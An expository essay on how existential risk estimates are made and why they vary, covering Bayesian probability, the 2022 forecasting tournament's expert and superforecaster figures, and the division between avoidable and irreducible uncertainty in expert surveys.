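# Reporting avoidable and irreducible uncertainty in existential risk estimates

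## What an existential risk estimate is

An existential risk estimate is a probability that humanity will go extinct, or lose its prospects in some equally permanent way, before a stated date. Researchers produce these estimates to compare threats, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, and to help funders and governments decide how much effort each threat deserves. Published estimates for the same threat over similar periods often differ by a factor of ten, and some differ by a factor of millions.

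### The events in question

Human extinction is the death of every human being, though surveys usually also count outcomes that leave a few survivors. The largest forecasting study to date counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe is a wider term, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". His book *The Precipice* (2020) contains some of the best-known estimates in the field. His definition includes extinction, but also, for instance, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. A global catastrophe is smaller and need not be permanent. Many surveys define it as the death of more than 10% of all people, which today is roughly 800 million.

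These terms are easy to confuse. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the century to 2120 at one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports this figure as Ord's probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the event and the date. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of that large forecasting study, warns that Ord's estimate can't be compared directly with the study's numbers because it uses a broader definition and a later date.

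### The probability of something that can happen only once

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. It begins with two ways of understanding probability. On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often something happens over many repetitions. For example, an insurer can put the yearly chance of a house fire at one in a thousand because about one in every thousand houses catches fire each year. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, which its holder should be able to justify and should revise as evidence comes in.

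Extinction has no series of repetitions behind it, so most estimates of it are Bayesian. Someone who gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blind, from an urn with 3 red balls and 97 white ones. The figure depends on what that person knows. Two people can therefore give different figures without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. The rule for revising a belief is Bayes' theorem:

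P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and P(H) is the prior, the degree of belief in H before seeing the evidence. In most sciences, the prior soon stops mattering because data accumulate. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about human extinction is sparse, so the prior matters more than usual.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives would not help much either. Suppose somebody thinks a 3% risk of extinction by 2100 and a 0.38% risk are equally likely to be correct, and humanity survives to 2100. Survival had a probability of 97% under the higher risk and 99.62% under the lower, so by Bayes' theorem the person's belief in the higher risk should fall only from 50% to 49.3%. One can test ordinary forecasts by collecting hundreds of them and checking whether the events a forecaster called 3% likely happened about 3% of the time. Philip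 Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered this kind of scoring, asks forecasters to predict something measurable, set a deadline and wait. The *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford notes that this plan is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty, in a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few reliable short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes.

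An existential risk estimate also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about what people will do to reduce the danger. Beard and colleagues interpret most estimates as assuming that people will keep working to reduce risks about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that, on the whole, this overstates the danger because it leaves out future technology and policy.

### Where the numbers come from

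The numbers come from past records, from models and from the judgement of experts.

Past records are most useful for estimating risks from natural hazards. Researchers count asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions and divide by the length of the record to get a yearly rate. But a short record can be misleading. Beard and colleagues consider a hypothetical asteroid impact with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing no such impact in a century is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%, and an observer who then relied on the count alone would underestimate the risk. Data on near misses, such as asteroids that passed close by, can partly correct this. However, nobody could have recorded an event that killed everyone, so the human past may look safer than it was. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

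When an event has no precedent but the steps leading to it do, researchers can use a model to estimate its probability. They estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply the results. For example, an experiment that makes influenza viruses more dangerous could start a pandemic if a laboratory worker became infected and containment then failed. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who criticised such experiments, and the virologist Ron Fouchier, who defended them, used the same simple model to estimate this risk. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million because they disagreed about the model's inputs.

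Expert judgement supplies the rest, which is a large share. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues examined, 45% relied at least partly on opinion with no direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence (AI). A typical example is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's poll of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, which produced a median estimate of 5% for the probability that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution.

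In practice, estimates mix sources such as models and personal judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways by 2070 and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He multiplied four probabilities, 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, to get about 14%. This calculation has the form of a model, but every input is Carlsmith's own judgement. Raising each input by ten percentage points would give 25%, and lowering each by ten would give 6%.

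Beard and colleagues rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value. None did well on all four. Asking a single expert scored very low on treatment of uncertainty and high on ease of use, which probably explains its popularity. Beard and colleagues wanted more structured elicitation, in which experts give their reasons, see those of others and revise their estimates, and they named AI as a subject that needed it. They also said that no superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, had yet tried to estimate the chance of human extinction.

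### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament is still the usual point of reference, though now a historical one. Participants faced 59 questions about long-run risks and related trends, and typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

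The superforecasters earned that name in Tetlock's earlier tournaments by accurately answering questions about topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold for a year or two. Finding experts took more work, as the economist Ezra Karger, the lead author, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts and in which fields. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of experts willing to give four months to the project, and he does not present them as representative of experts in general.

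Accounts of the tournament differ on the number of superforecasters. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table of results shows 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI extinction. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts (32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 each on biological and nuclear risk, and 9 on climate), which leaves 89 superforecasters out of 169 participants. Hadshar's two totals are evidently swapped, and 88 of the 89 superforecasters answered the AI extinction question, as did 29 of the 32 AI experts.

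The forecasting had four stages. Participants first gave their own probabilities without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. At every stage participants wrote out their reasons, which came to about five million words in total.

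The organisers offered payments, but not directly for the best-known results. They set aside bonuses for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For questions about 2100, they paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised in this way. Karger says more exactly that the probabilities the report concentrates on are the participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward.

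The headline estimates are medians, meaning that half the group gave a higher figure and half a lower one. The figures for extinction and catastrophe from any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the others come from Hadshar and from Karger's interview.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
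| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% (nuclear experts) |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |
| More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups agree on natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record. (At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but those are for extinction from any cause.) Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to close the gaps.

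Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no detectable relation to their estimates of the risk by 2100. The experts' better forecast on the Olympiad is therefore little reason to favour their darker view of the long run.

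### The spread inside each group

A median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. If five people answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 40%, the median is 0.4%, and it would still be 0.4% if the lowest answer were zero and the highest 100%. The mean of the same five answers is 8.7%, nearly all of it due to the person who answered 40%.

An ordinary chart running from 0 to 100% shows such a spread badly. About half of the superforecasters' answers on AI extinction would clump against the zero line, where one in a thousand and one in a billion look alike. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios cover equal distances. Each step multiplies the probability by ten, so the distance from 1% to 10% is the same as from 0.0001% to 0.001%. A probability *p* sits at log₁₀ *p*, so 10% is at −1, 1% at −2 and 0.1% at −3. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% falls at about −2.4 and the AI experts' 3% at about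 −1.5, so the much-discussed gap between the two groups is a little less than one step.

The superforecasters' individual answers to that question span eleven orders of magnitude, so the highest is about 100 billion times the lowest. This excludes answers of exactly zero, which can't be placed on a logarithmic scale. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers fall between one in a thousand and near certainty, a range of about three orders of magnitude, and two are far below the rest. The same experts' probabilities for extinction by 2030 span roughly ten orders of magnitude.

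A single eccentric answer can stretch these ranges by several steps, and a group of 88 is more likely to contain one than a group of 29. Karger also thinks that most people have little feel for probabilities so far below those of daily life, so the difference between an answer of one in ten million and one in ten billion may mean little. But even without the outliers, the AI experts' highest answers are still several hundred times their lowest.

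### The numbers in public debate

Such figures reached a mass audience in September 2026 under the name p(doom), after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed estimates from 10–25% (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). It cautioned that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, in a BBC interview quoted by Harford.

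### Where error can enter

- the choice of respondents, including who volunteers and who drops out
- the number of respondents, since a median of 29 answers can shift by chance
- the definition of the event, and the date by which it must happen
- the form of the answer: in one test on the public, a switch from percentages to odds, with examples of rare events, lowered the median by six orders of magnitude
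- the reasoning of each respondent, who may be overconfident or unused to very small probabilities
- the rule that turns many answers into one, such as the median or the mean
- the steps of a model and the values that the modeller puts into it
- gaps in the historical record
- careless quotation, when a writer repeats a figure without its event or its date
- ignorance of the future: inventions, policies and conflicts that nobody can yet foresee

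## What makes uncertainty avoidable or irreducible

Researchers could correct some errors in a survey of risk estimates by asking more people or rewording a question, but other errors would remain however good the survey was. Uncertainty is avoidable if a better or larger study could remove it at a foreseeable cost. It is irreducible if no inquiry could remove it before a decision has to be made, such as how much a government should spend on pandemic defences next year. Both labels therefore depend on when the decision is due and what methods people have by then. The same uncertainty can be irreducible for a decision due in March and avoidable for one due in ten years.

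Most questions contain some of each. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show how to measure the two parts. They start from a decision and a penalty for getting it wrong. Uncertainty, for them, is the penalty that a forecaster expects to pay even after making the best forecast she can. The reducible part is then a subtraction:

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − uncertainty expected after the inquiry

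Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one of which lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A forecaster draws one without knowing which it is, and her best forecast that the next toss will be heads is 50%. Her penalty is the squared distance between forecast and result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A forecaster who believes the probability of heads is *p* expects a penalty of *p* × (1 − *p*), which here is 0.25. With unlimited practice tosses, she would learn which coin she holds. Her forecast would become 80% or 20%, and her expected penalty would be 0.16 either way. The reducible part of her uncertainty is therefore 0.09, and the remaining 0.16 is irreducible.

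One practice toss would move her forecast to 68% or 32% and lower the expected penalty to about 0.22. This reduction is roughly a third of what unlimited tosses would achieve. Bickford Smith and colleagues think gains from limited data deserve more attention than the theoretical maximum, since nobody has infinite data.

The size of the reducible part also depends on the penalty used to measure uncertainty. Consider again the person evenly torn between a 3% and a 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100, whose overall probability is the average, 1.69%. Learning which figure was right would remove only 1% of her uncertainty under the squared penalty, because extinction is improbable either way. It would remove about 7% under a logarithmic penalty, which is harsher on confident mistakes. But a funder comparing AI with nuclear war would learn a great deal, because one figure is about eight times the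 other.

### Chance and ignorance

There are many other ways to divide uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) mentions a scheme with twelve sources of uncertainty, five due to variability and seven to limited knowledge. Three simpler divisions are easy to confuse with the division between avoidable and irreducible uncertainty.

The nearest distinction is between aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). He asks his audience for the probability of heads before he flips a coin, and again after he has flipped it, looked at it and covered it up. Most people hesitate the second time and then repeat "50–50", although the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance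 of the result.

Engineers use a more practical definition. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she doesn't. This is close to the distinction between avoidable and irreducible uncertainty, but it ignores how much time and money the reduction would take. A geologist may know how to improve an estimate of supervolcanic risk by drilling at a hundred sites for thirty years. That uncertainty is epistemic, but it is irreducible if the estimate is needed for a budget due next spring.

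Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also give a mathematical reason to separate chance from ignorance. Ignorance about a common cause makes events depend on one another. The probability of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% with a fair coin but 5.4% with a coin drawn from the bag, about 55 times higher, even though the probability of heads on the first toss is 50% in both cases.

The same thing happens with a yearly risk. Suppose a forecaster believes a threat has a constant yearly probability of either 0.1% or 1%, and considers them equally likely. Over a century, the lower rate gives a 10% chance of disaster and the higher rate 63%, so her probability for the century should be about 36%. If she averaged the two rates first and treated the years as independent, she would get 42%.

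### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. People face risk when they know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. They face uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty, when the situation is too unusual for them to form such a group.

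One of Knight's examples of risk is the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer who knows what proportion will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such proportion to rely on, because no other factory is in quite the same position. Estimating the risk of human extinction is much more like the manufacturer's problem than the champagne producer's.

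Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is not the same as the distinction between avoidable and irreducible uncertainty. Someone about to throw a fair die faces risk in Knight's sense, because the odds are known, but no inquiry will tell her which face will come up. A survey reader may have no way to calculate the odds that a respondent understood an ambiguous word in a particular way, but asking the respondent would settle it.

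The division is also a matter of degree. Knight accepted that nothing is entirely unique, so there are always some grounds for judging how likely an estimate is to be wrong. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that clear cases of known probabilities come mostly from textbooks, where the author stipulates that a coin is fair. Nearly every existential risk estimate falls on the side of Knightian uncertainty, so the label barely helps distinguish between them.

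### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. They add that the forces shaping the long-term future may be hard to imagine from present experience. *Back to WHAT?* (2020), an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, uses "ignorance" for cases where people know only some of the possible outcomes.

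Deep uncertainty in this field is best understood as uncertainty where people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. Uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is shallow because everyone agrees on all three. For existential risk, an incomplete list of outcomes matters more than a dispute about values, because hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be bad.

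There are also degrees of depth. Spiegelhalter and Riesch (2011), in *Don't know, can't know*, set out five levels, which Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% for disaster from power-seeking AI can illustrate:

- the event: even if 14% is right, the disaster may or may not happen
- the parameters: Carlsmith's four inputs may be too high or too low
- the model: a different chain of steps might describe the danger better
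- inadequacies that the modeller knows about, such as leaving out harm that people cause with AI on purpose
- inadequacies that nobody has noticed

The last two levels are easy to overlook because they are outside the model. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that a factor missing from a model doesn't widen the model's error bars. He retells a philosophers' story about a turkey that is fed every morning, grows more confident with each meal, and is most confident on the morning the farmer kills it. Similarly, the range of 6% to 25% around Carlsmith's estimate doesn't allow for a missing step.

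Deep uncertainty can be reducible. For example, better records of laboratory accidents could close at least part of the gap between Marc Lipsitch's and Ron Fouchier's estimates of the danger of influenza experiments. Uncertainty can also be irreducible without being deep. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but everyone agrees on the odds.

### Three layers in a published estimate

All these divisions concern what a forecaster knows about the world. A published estimate also usually comes from a survey, which adds its own errors, so it helps to separate three layers.

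Recording error is the gap between the headline estimate, meaning the single figure that people usually quote, and what the relevant group of people believes. A vague question or a small panel can produce it. Judgement error is the gap between what the group believes and what the best use of the evidence would support, counting evidence that people could still collect before the decision. Irreducible uncertainty is what would remain even then. If the outcome counts as 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 when it doesn't, the layers add up:

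headline − outcome = (headline − belief) + (belief − best estimate) + (best estimate − outcome)

Suppose a survey reports a 3% risk, a perfect survey of the same profession would have found 2%, and the best possible inquiry would have arrived at 0.5%. If no catastrophe follows, the total error of 3 percentage points consists of 1 point of recording error, 1.5 points of judgement error and 0.5 points that nobody could have avoided. In practice, nobody can observe the 0.5%, so researchers can measure recording error far more easily than judgement error.

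Errors in different layers can also cancel, so recording experts' beliefs more accurately doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast. If experts believe the risk is 2%, the best estimate is 1% and a clumsy survey happens to report 1%, then a better survey would move the reported figure away from the best estimate. The better survey would still be worth having, because readers would learn what experts think.

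The 2022 tournament shows why the layers need separate treatment. Larger panels would have made the superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI more precise, but probably wouldn't have narrowed the gap between them, since months of debate between the groups hardly did. Either at least one group was using the evidence badly, or the evidence was compatible with both estimates.

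Two careful people may start from different priors, with no agreed way to say which is better. This is a problem for the idea of a best estimate. Where several answers are equally defensible, it seems right to treat the difference between them as irreducible, since no inquiry available in time would show which one is better.

### A test for placing an item

An analyst can decide whether an uncertainty is avoidable by asking what would reduce it, what resources that would take, and how soon it could be done. The table gives rough answers for five cases.

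| Source of uncertainty | What would shrink it | Cost | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A die already thrown but hidden under a cup | Lifting the cup | Nothing | At once |
| A median from a panel of 14 experts | Asking more experts | Fees and recruitment | Months |
| An ambiguous word in a question | Defining the word and asking again | Small | Weeks |
| An asteroid's orbit | More observations | Telescope time | Days to years, depending on when it is visible |
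| The aims of a future AI system | Examining the system once it exists | Unknown | Perhaps after the decision |

Whether uncertainty about a die roll is avoidable depends on who is uncertain. Spiegelhalter and Riesch treat uncertainty as a relation between a person and what they are uncertain about. If a die is rolled under a cup, a croupier who has looked under the cup knows the result. A gambler who must bet before the cup comes off faces irreducible uncertainty, even though the die has already landed.

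Randomly selecting the panel of 14 introduces chance error, but that error can be reduced. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates whether an error is statistical, which depends on its source, from whether anyone can reduce it. Sampling error is the chance difference between the answer of the people asked and the answer of the whole group. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents, so asking 56 experts instead of 14 would roughly halve it. If only 30 people in the world know the subject, asking all 30 would remove it. In either case the survey would come closer to what experts believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

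Ambiguity is easier to prevent than to repair. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, tells its scientists to make sure the question is well defined before they analyse any uncertainty. A survey organiser who asks about "doom" can run a pilot study to find out whether people take it to mean extinction or something milder. Someone reading the results fifteen years later may be unable to trace the respondents to ask what they meant, which would make the ambiguity irreducible for that reader.

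The asteroid example shows how an estimate changes as avoidable uncertainty disappears. Suppose early observations show only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a stretch of a million kilometres. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Further observations narrow the stretch to 100,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the probability rises to about 13%, and if not, it falls to zero. More observations will eventually bring the probability close to 0 or 100%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed.

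The risk of extinction also depends on how humanity responds to an asteroid. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that scientists can estimate how often giant asteroids strike, but have no reliable way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect one. The analyst should therefore apply the test separately to the orbit and the human response. Uncertainty about the orbit is avoidable, but much of the uncertainty about the response is not.

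Uncertainty about the aims of a future AI system, meaning the results that its behaviour would tend to bring about, also has avoidable and irreducible parts. Experiments on existing systems can show how training shapes behaviour, so that part is avoidable. The rest depends on designs that engineers haven't yet chosen and rules that governments haven't yet written. Lempert and colleagues regard this dependence on future people's decisions as the defining difficulty of long-term policy. This part is irreducible for someone setting a research budget today, but some of it will have become avoidable by the time a company decides whether to release the finished system, because its staff can test the system first.

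### What uncertainty about a probability can mean

Forecasters often give a range, for instance that the risk is "somewhere between 1% and 10%". This can mean three different things.

A range may show how much experts disagree, even if each is quite sure of their own estimate. For example, one expert may put the risk at 1% and another at 10%. A larger survey would measure this spread better but would not necessarily narrow it.

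It may instead describe how far one person expects to change her mind. Knight noticed that a businessman forms an estimate and also judges how likely it is to be right. An estimate has high resilience if the person who made it expects further thought or evidence to move it very little. The forecaster with the bent coin says 50% but expects to change her estimate after one toss. If she knew the coin was fair, she would also say 50%, but she would not expect to change it.

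A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For the asteroid, a one-in-ten chance of rising to 13% and a nine-in-ten chance of falling to zero average out to 1.3%. Nobody can consistently put a risk at 0.1% while believing there is a one-in-five chance that next year's research will raise it to 1% or more, because that possibility alone would contribute at least 0.2% to the average. To be consistent, someone who gives a tiny probability must also think that alarming new evidence is unlikely.

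Finally, a range may express doubt about an objective chance, as it routinely does in engineering. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the wind on a building varies at random, but engineers must estimate the pattern of variation from past records. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes reporting the epistemic probability of an aleatory probability. For example, a designer might be 90% confident that the yearly chance of excessive swaying is below one in a hundred.

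The distinction between avoidable and irreducible uncertainty makes sense for extinction only if extinction has an objective probability that we can be uncertain about. Spiegelhalter accepts something close to objective probabilities for dice, large collections of gas molecules and genetic inheritance. For most other subjects, including risk analysis and climate, he thinks forecasters have no true probability to estimate.

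In some cases he allows people to act as if there were one, because of a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If someone's probability for a sequence of events doesn't depend on the order of the events, her beliefs have the same mathematical form as a belief in some fixed but unknown chance. De Finetti also wrote that "probability does not exist". According to *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* (Costa, 2026), he meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world.

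The theorem applies fairly well to asteroid impacts, because the risk is much the same from one century to the next, but not to the first arrival of a new technology, which belongs to no obvious sequence of similar events. A forecaster who says that the "true" risk from AI is between 1% and 10% may really be reporting how much she expects to change her mind.

For a single event, doubt about the chance doesn't change the probability, which is the average of the possible chances, as when 3% and 0.38% became 1.69%. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* reports that Bayesians think one probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, whatever its source. Knight similarly concluded that when only one case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act. The distinction between avoidable and irreducible uncertainty becomes useful when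 someone asks whether the estimate will change.

### Whether anything is irreducible

A determinist might object that all uncertainty is ignorance. A tossed coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so anyone who knew its exact speed, spin and height could predict how it would land. Knight takes this reasoning to its conclusion in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he argues that if people were exactly alike and lived in exactly the same circumstances, they would all die at once, and the idea of a probability of death would be meaningless. On this view, a better-informed forecaster could always do better, so anyone who calls an uncertainty irreducible has stopped investigating too soon.

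Knight rejected the view. He thought calculations about dice work because, once people have removed every measurable bias, the remaining causes really don't favour any face. Some quantum events may also have no cause, though Spiegelhalter thinks they have a negligible effect on everyday life.

The definition of "irreducible" used here does not require settling that argument, because it concerns only inquiries that people could complete before a decision. The stress on every rock in the Earth's crust may already fix the date of the next great earthquake, but no one can measure every rock. The present state of the world may also already fix who will build which weapons in 2080, but that does not make a minister who has to choose this year any better informed.

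The objection is still a useful warning against treating the label "irreducible" as permanent. An analyst who calls an uncertainty irreducible should be able to name the inquiry that would reduce it and explain why nobody can finish that inquiry in time.

### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Critics can also object that the labels describe only a modeller's choices, since adding a variable can move an uncertainty from one category to the other. The uncertainty in a coin toss is aleatory (irreducible) in an ordinary model but epistemic (reducible) in a model that tracks the coin's motion, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a given model. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in AI agents, finds that conflicting definitions have blurred the line between reducible and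 irreducible uncertainty. Fauriat calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining the model.

Whether uncertainty is avoidable or irreducible depends on the analyst's situation, but the classification isn't arbitrary. Once she has fixed the decision date, budget and available methods, there is a fact about whether an inquiry would reduce the uncertainty. For example, if no new observations of an asteroid can be made before the decision date, relabelling the uncertainty about its orbit won't make it reducible. EFSA similarly describes uncertainty as "personal and temporal", with no single true value, but still requires an uncertainty analysis in all its scientific assessments.

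When it is unclear whether an uncertainty is avoidable or irreducible, the analyst can try both labels. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States uses this approach in a safety study, testing whether the findings hold when uncertainties move from one category to the other. If the advice is the same under both labels, the choice between them does no harm.

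If the advice changes, the analyst has to forecast how soon an inquiry would deliver results, and that forecast can be wrong. For example, whether research will explain how AI systems acquire their aims before a particular system exists depends on how fast both the research and AI development progress. Forecasters have a poor record on AI development at least, as the tournament's forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad showed.

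## Error from who is asked

The organiser of a survey on nuclear war may want to know what nuclear experts as a whole believe, but she will hear from only some of them. Those who answer may, by chance, be more pessimistic than their colleagues, which is sampling error. She may also have invited too many people from think tanks and too few from weapons laboratories. Or the people who ignored her invitation may think differently from those who accepted it, which survey researchers call non-response bias. Recruiting more people in the same way shrinks the sampling error but doesn't correct an unbalanced invitation list or non-response bias.

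### How far luck can move a median

Suppose 14 people drawn at random from a large profession each give a probability, and an analyst ranks their answers from lowest to highest. The profession's median answer is unknown, but by definition half its members would answer below it and half above. Each of the 14 answers is therefore equally likely to fall below or above that median, like the toss of a fair coin.

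The profession's median is lower than the 3rd answer only if two or fewer of the 14 people answered below it. Fourteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely ways. One of these has no "below" at all, 14 have exactly one and 91 have exactly two, which makes 106. Another 106 have two or fewer "above", and these put the profession's median higher than the 12th answer. So the chance that the median lies between the 3rd and 12th answers is

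1 − 212 / 16,384 = 98.7%

The range from the 4th answer to the 11th is narrower and fails more often. It also misses when exactly three people fall on one side, which happens in 364 ways at each end, so its coverage is 1 − 940 / 16,384, or 94.3%. Coverage here means the share of such ranges that would contain the profession's median if the analyst kept drawing new panels of 14. For a panel of *n* people, the range from the *k*th lowest to the *k*th highest answer has coverage

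1 − 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k* − 1)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of *n*.

The answers affect the width of each range but not its coverage. Suppose the 14 answers, in per cent, are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30. The median is 0.5%. The 98.7% range runs from 0.01% to 5%, a factor of 500, and the 94.3% range from 0.03% to 3%, a factor of 100. If the same people had forecast next year's inflation and all answered between 2% and 4%, neither range could have exceeded a factor of two. Small panels are common in many subjects, but they produce wider ranges here because people's answers about extinction differ by orders of magnitude.

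A larger panel narrows the confidence interval for the median, but slowly. With 14 people, an interval with about 95% coverage runs from the 4th to the 11th answer and includes 57% of the panel. With 56 people, it runs from the 21st to the 36th answer and includes 29%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) quotes 95% intervals for the median estimates of AI extinction risk from the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, a factor of about 20, and the superforecasters' runs from 0.10% to 0.75%. These intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer draws thousands of simulated panels at random from the real answers and records how much the median varies.

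Bootstrapping and the coin-toss argument both assume random sampling, but the tournament's experts were volunteers. Their interval therefore shows how much the result would vary between random samples, even though the experts weren't a random sample. The answers must also be independent, and the tournament's participants argued in teams before they settled on final forecasts. If a persuasive member swayed the rest of a team, the 29 answers contain less information than 29 people working alone would have given, and the interval should be wider than the published one.

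### Whose median it is

An interval for a median means little unless we know whose median it is. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were asked to assume that such machines would one day exist and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

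| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

All four groups can fairly claim to be experts on AI, yet the highest group mean is four times the lowest. The overall mean was 18%, but the combined respondents don't represent any natural population. It is this high because people from the conferences on general intelligence, who were the most worried, also replied at the highest rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the overall mean to about 12%.

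Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences whose participants were most likely to answer their survey, and they think most people in the other two groups didn't know them. People reply more often to an invitation from a name they recognise, so those who know the researchers tend to be overrepresented in the combined results.

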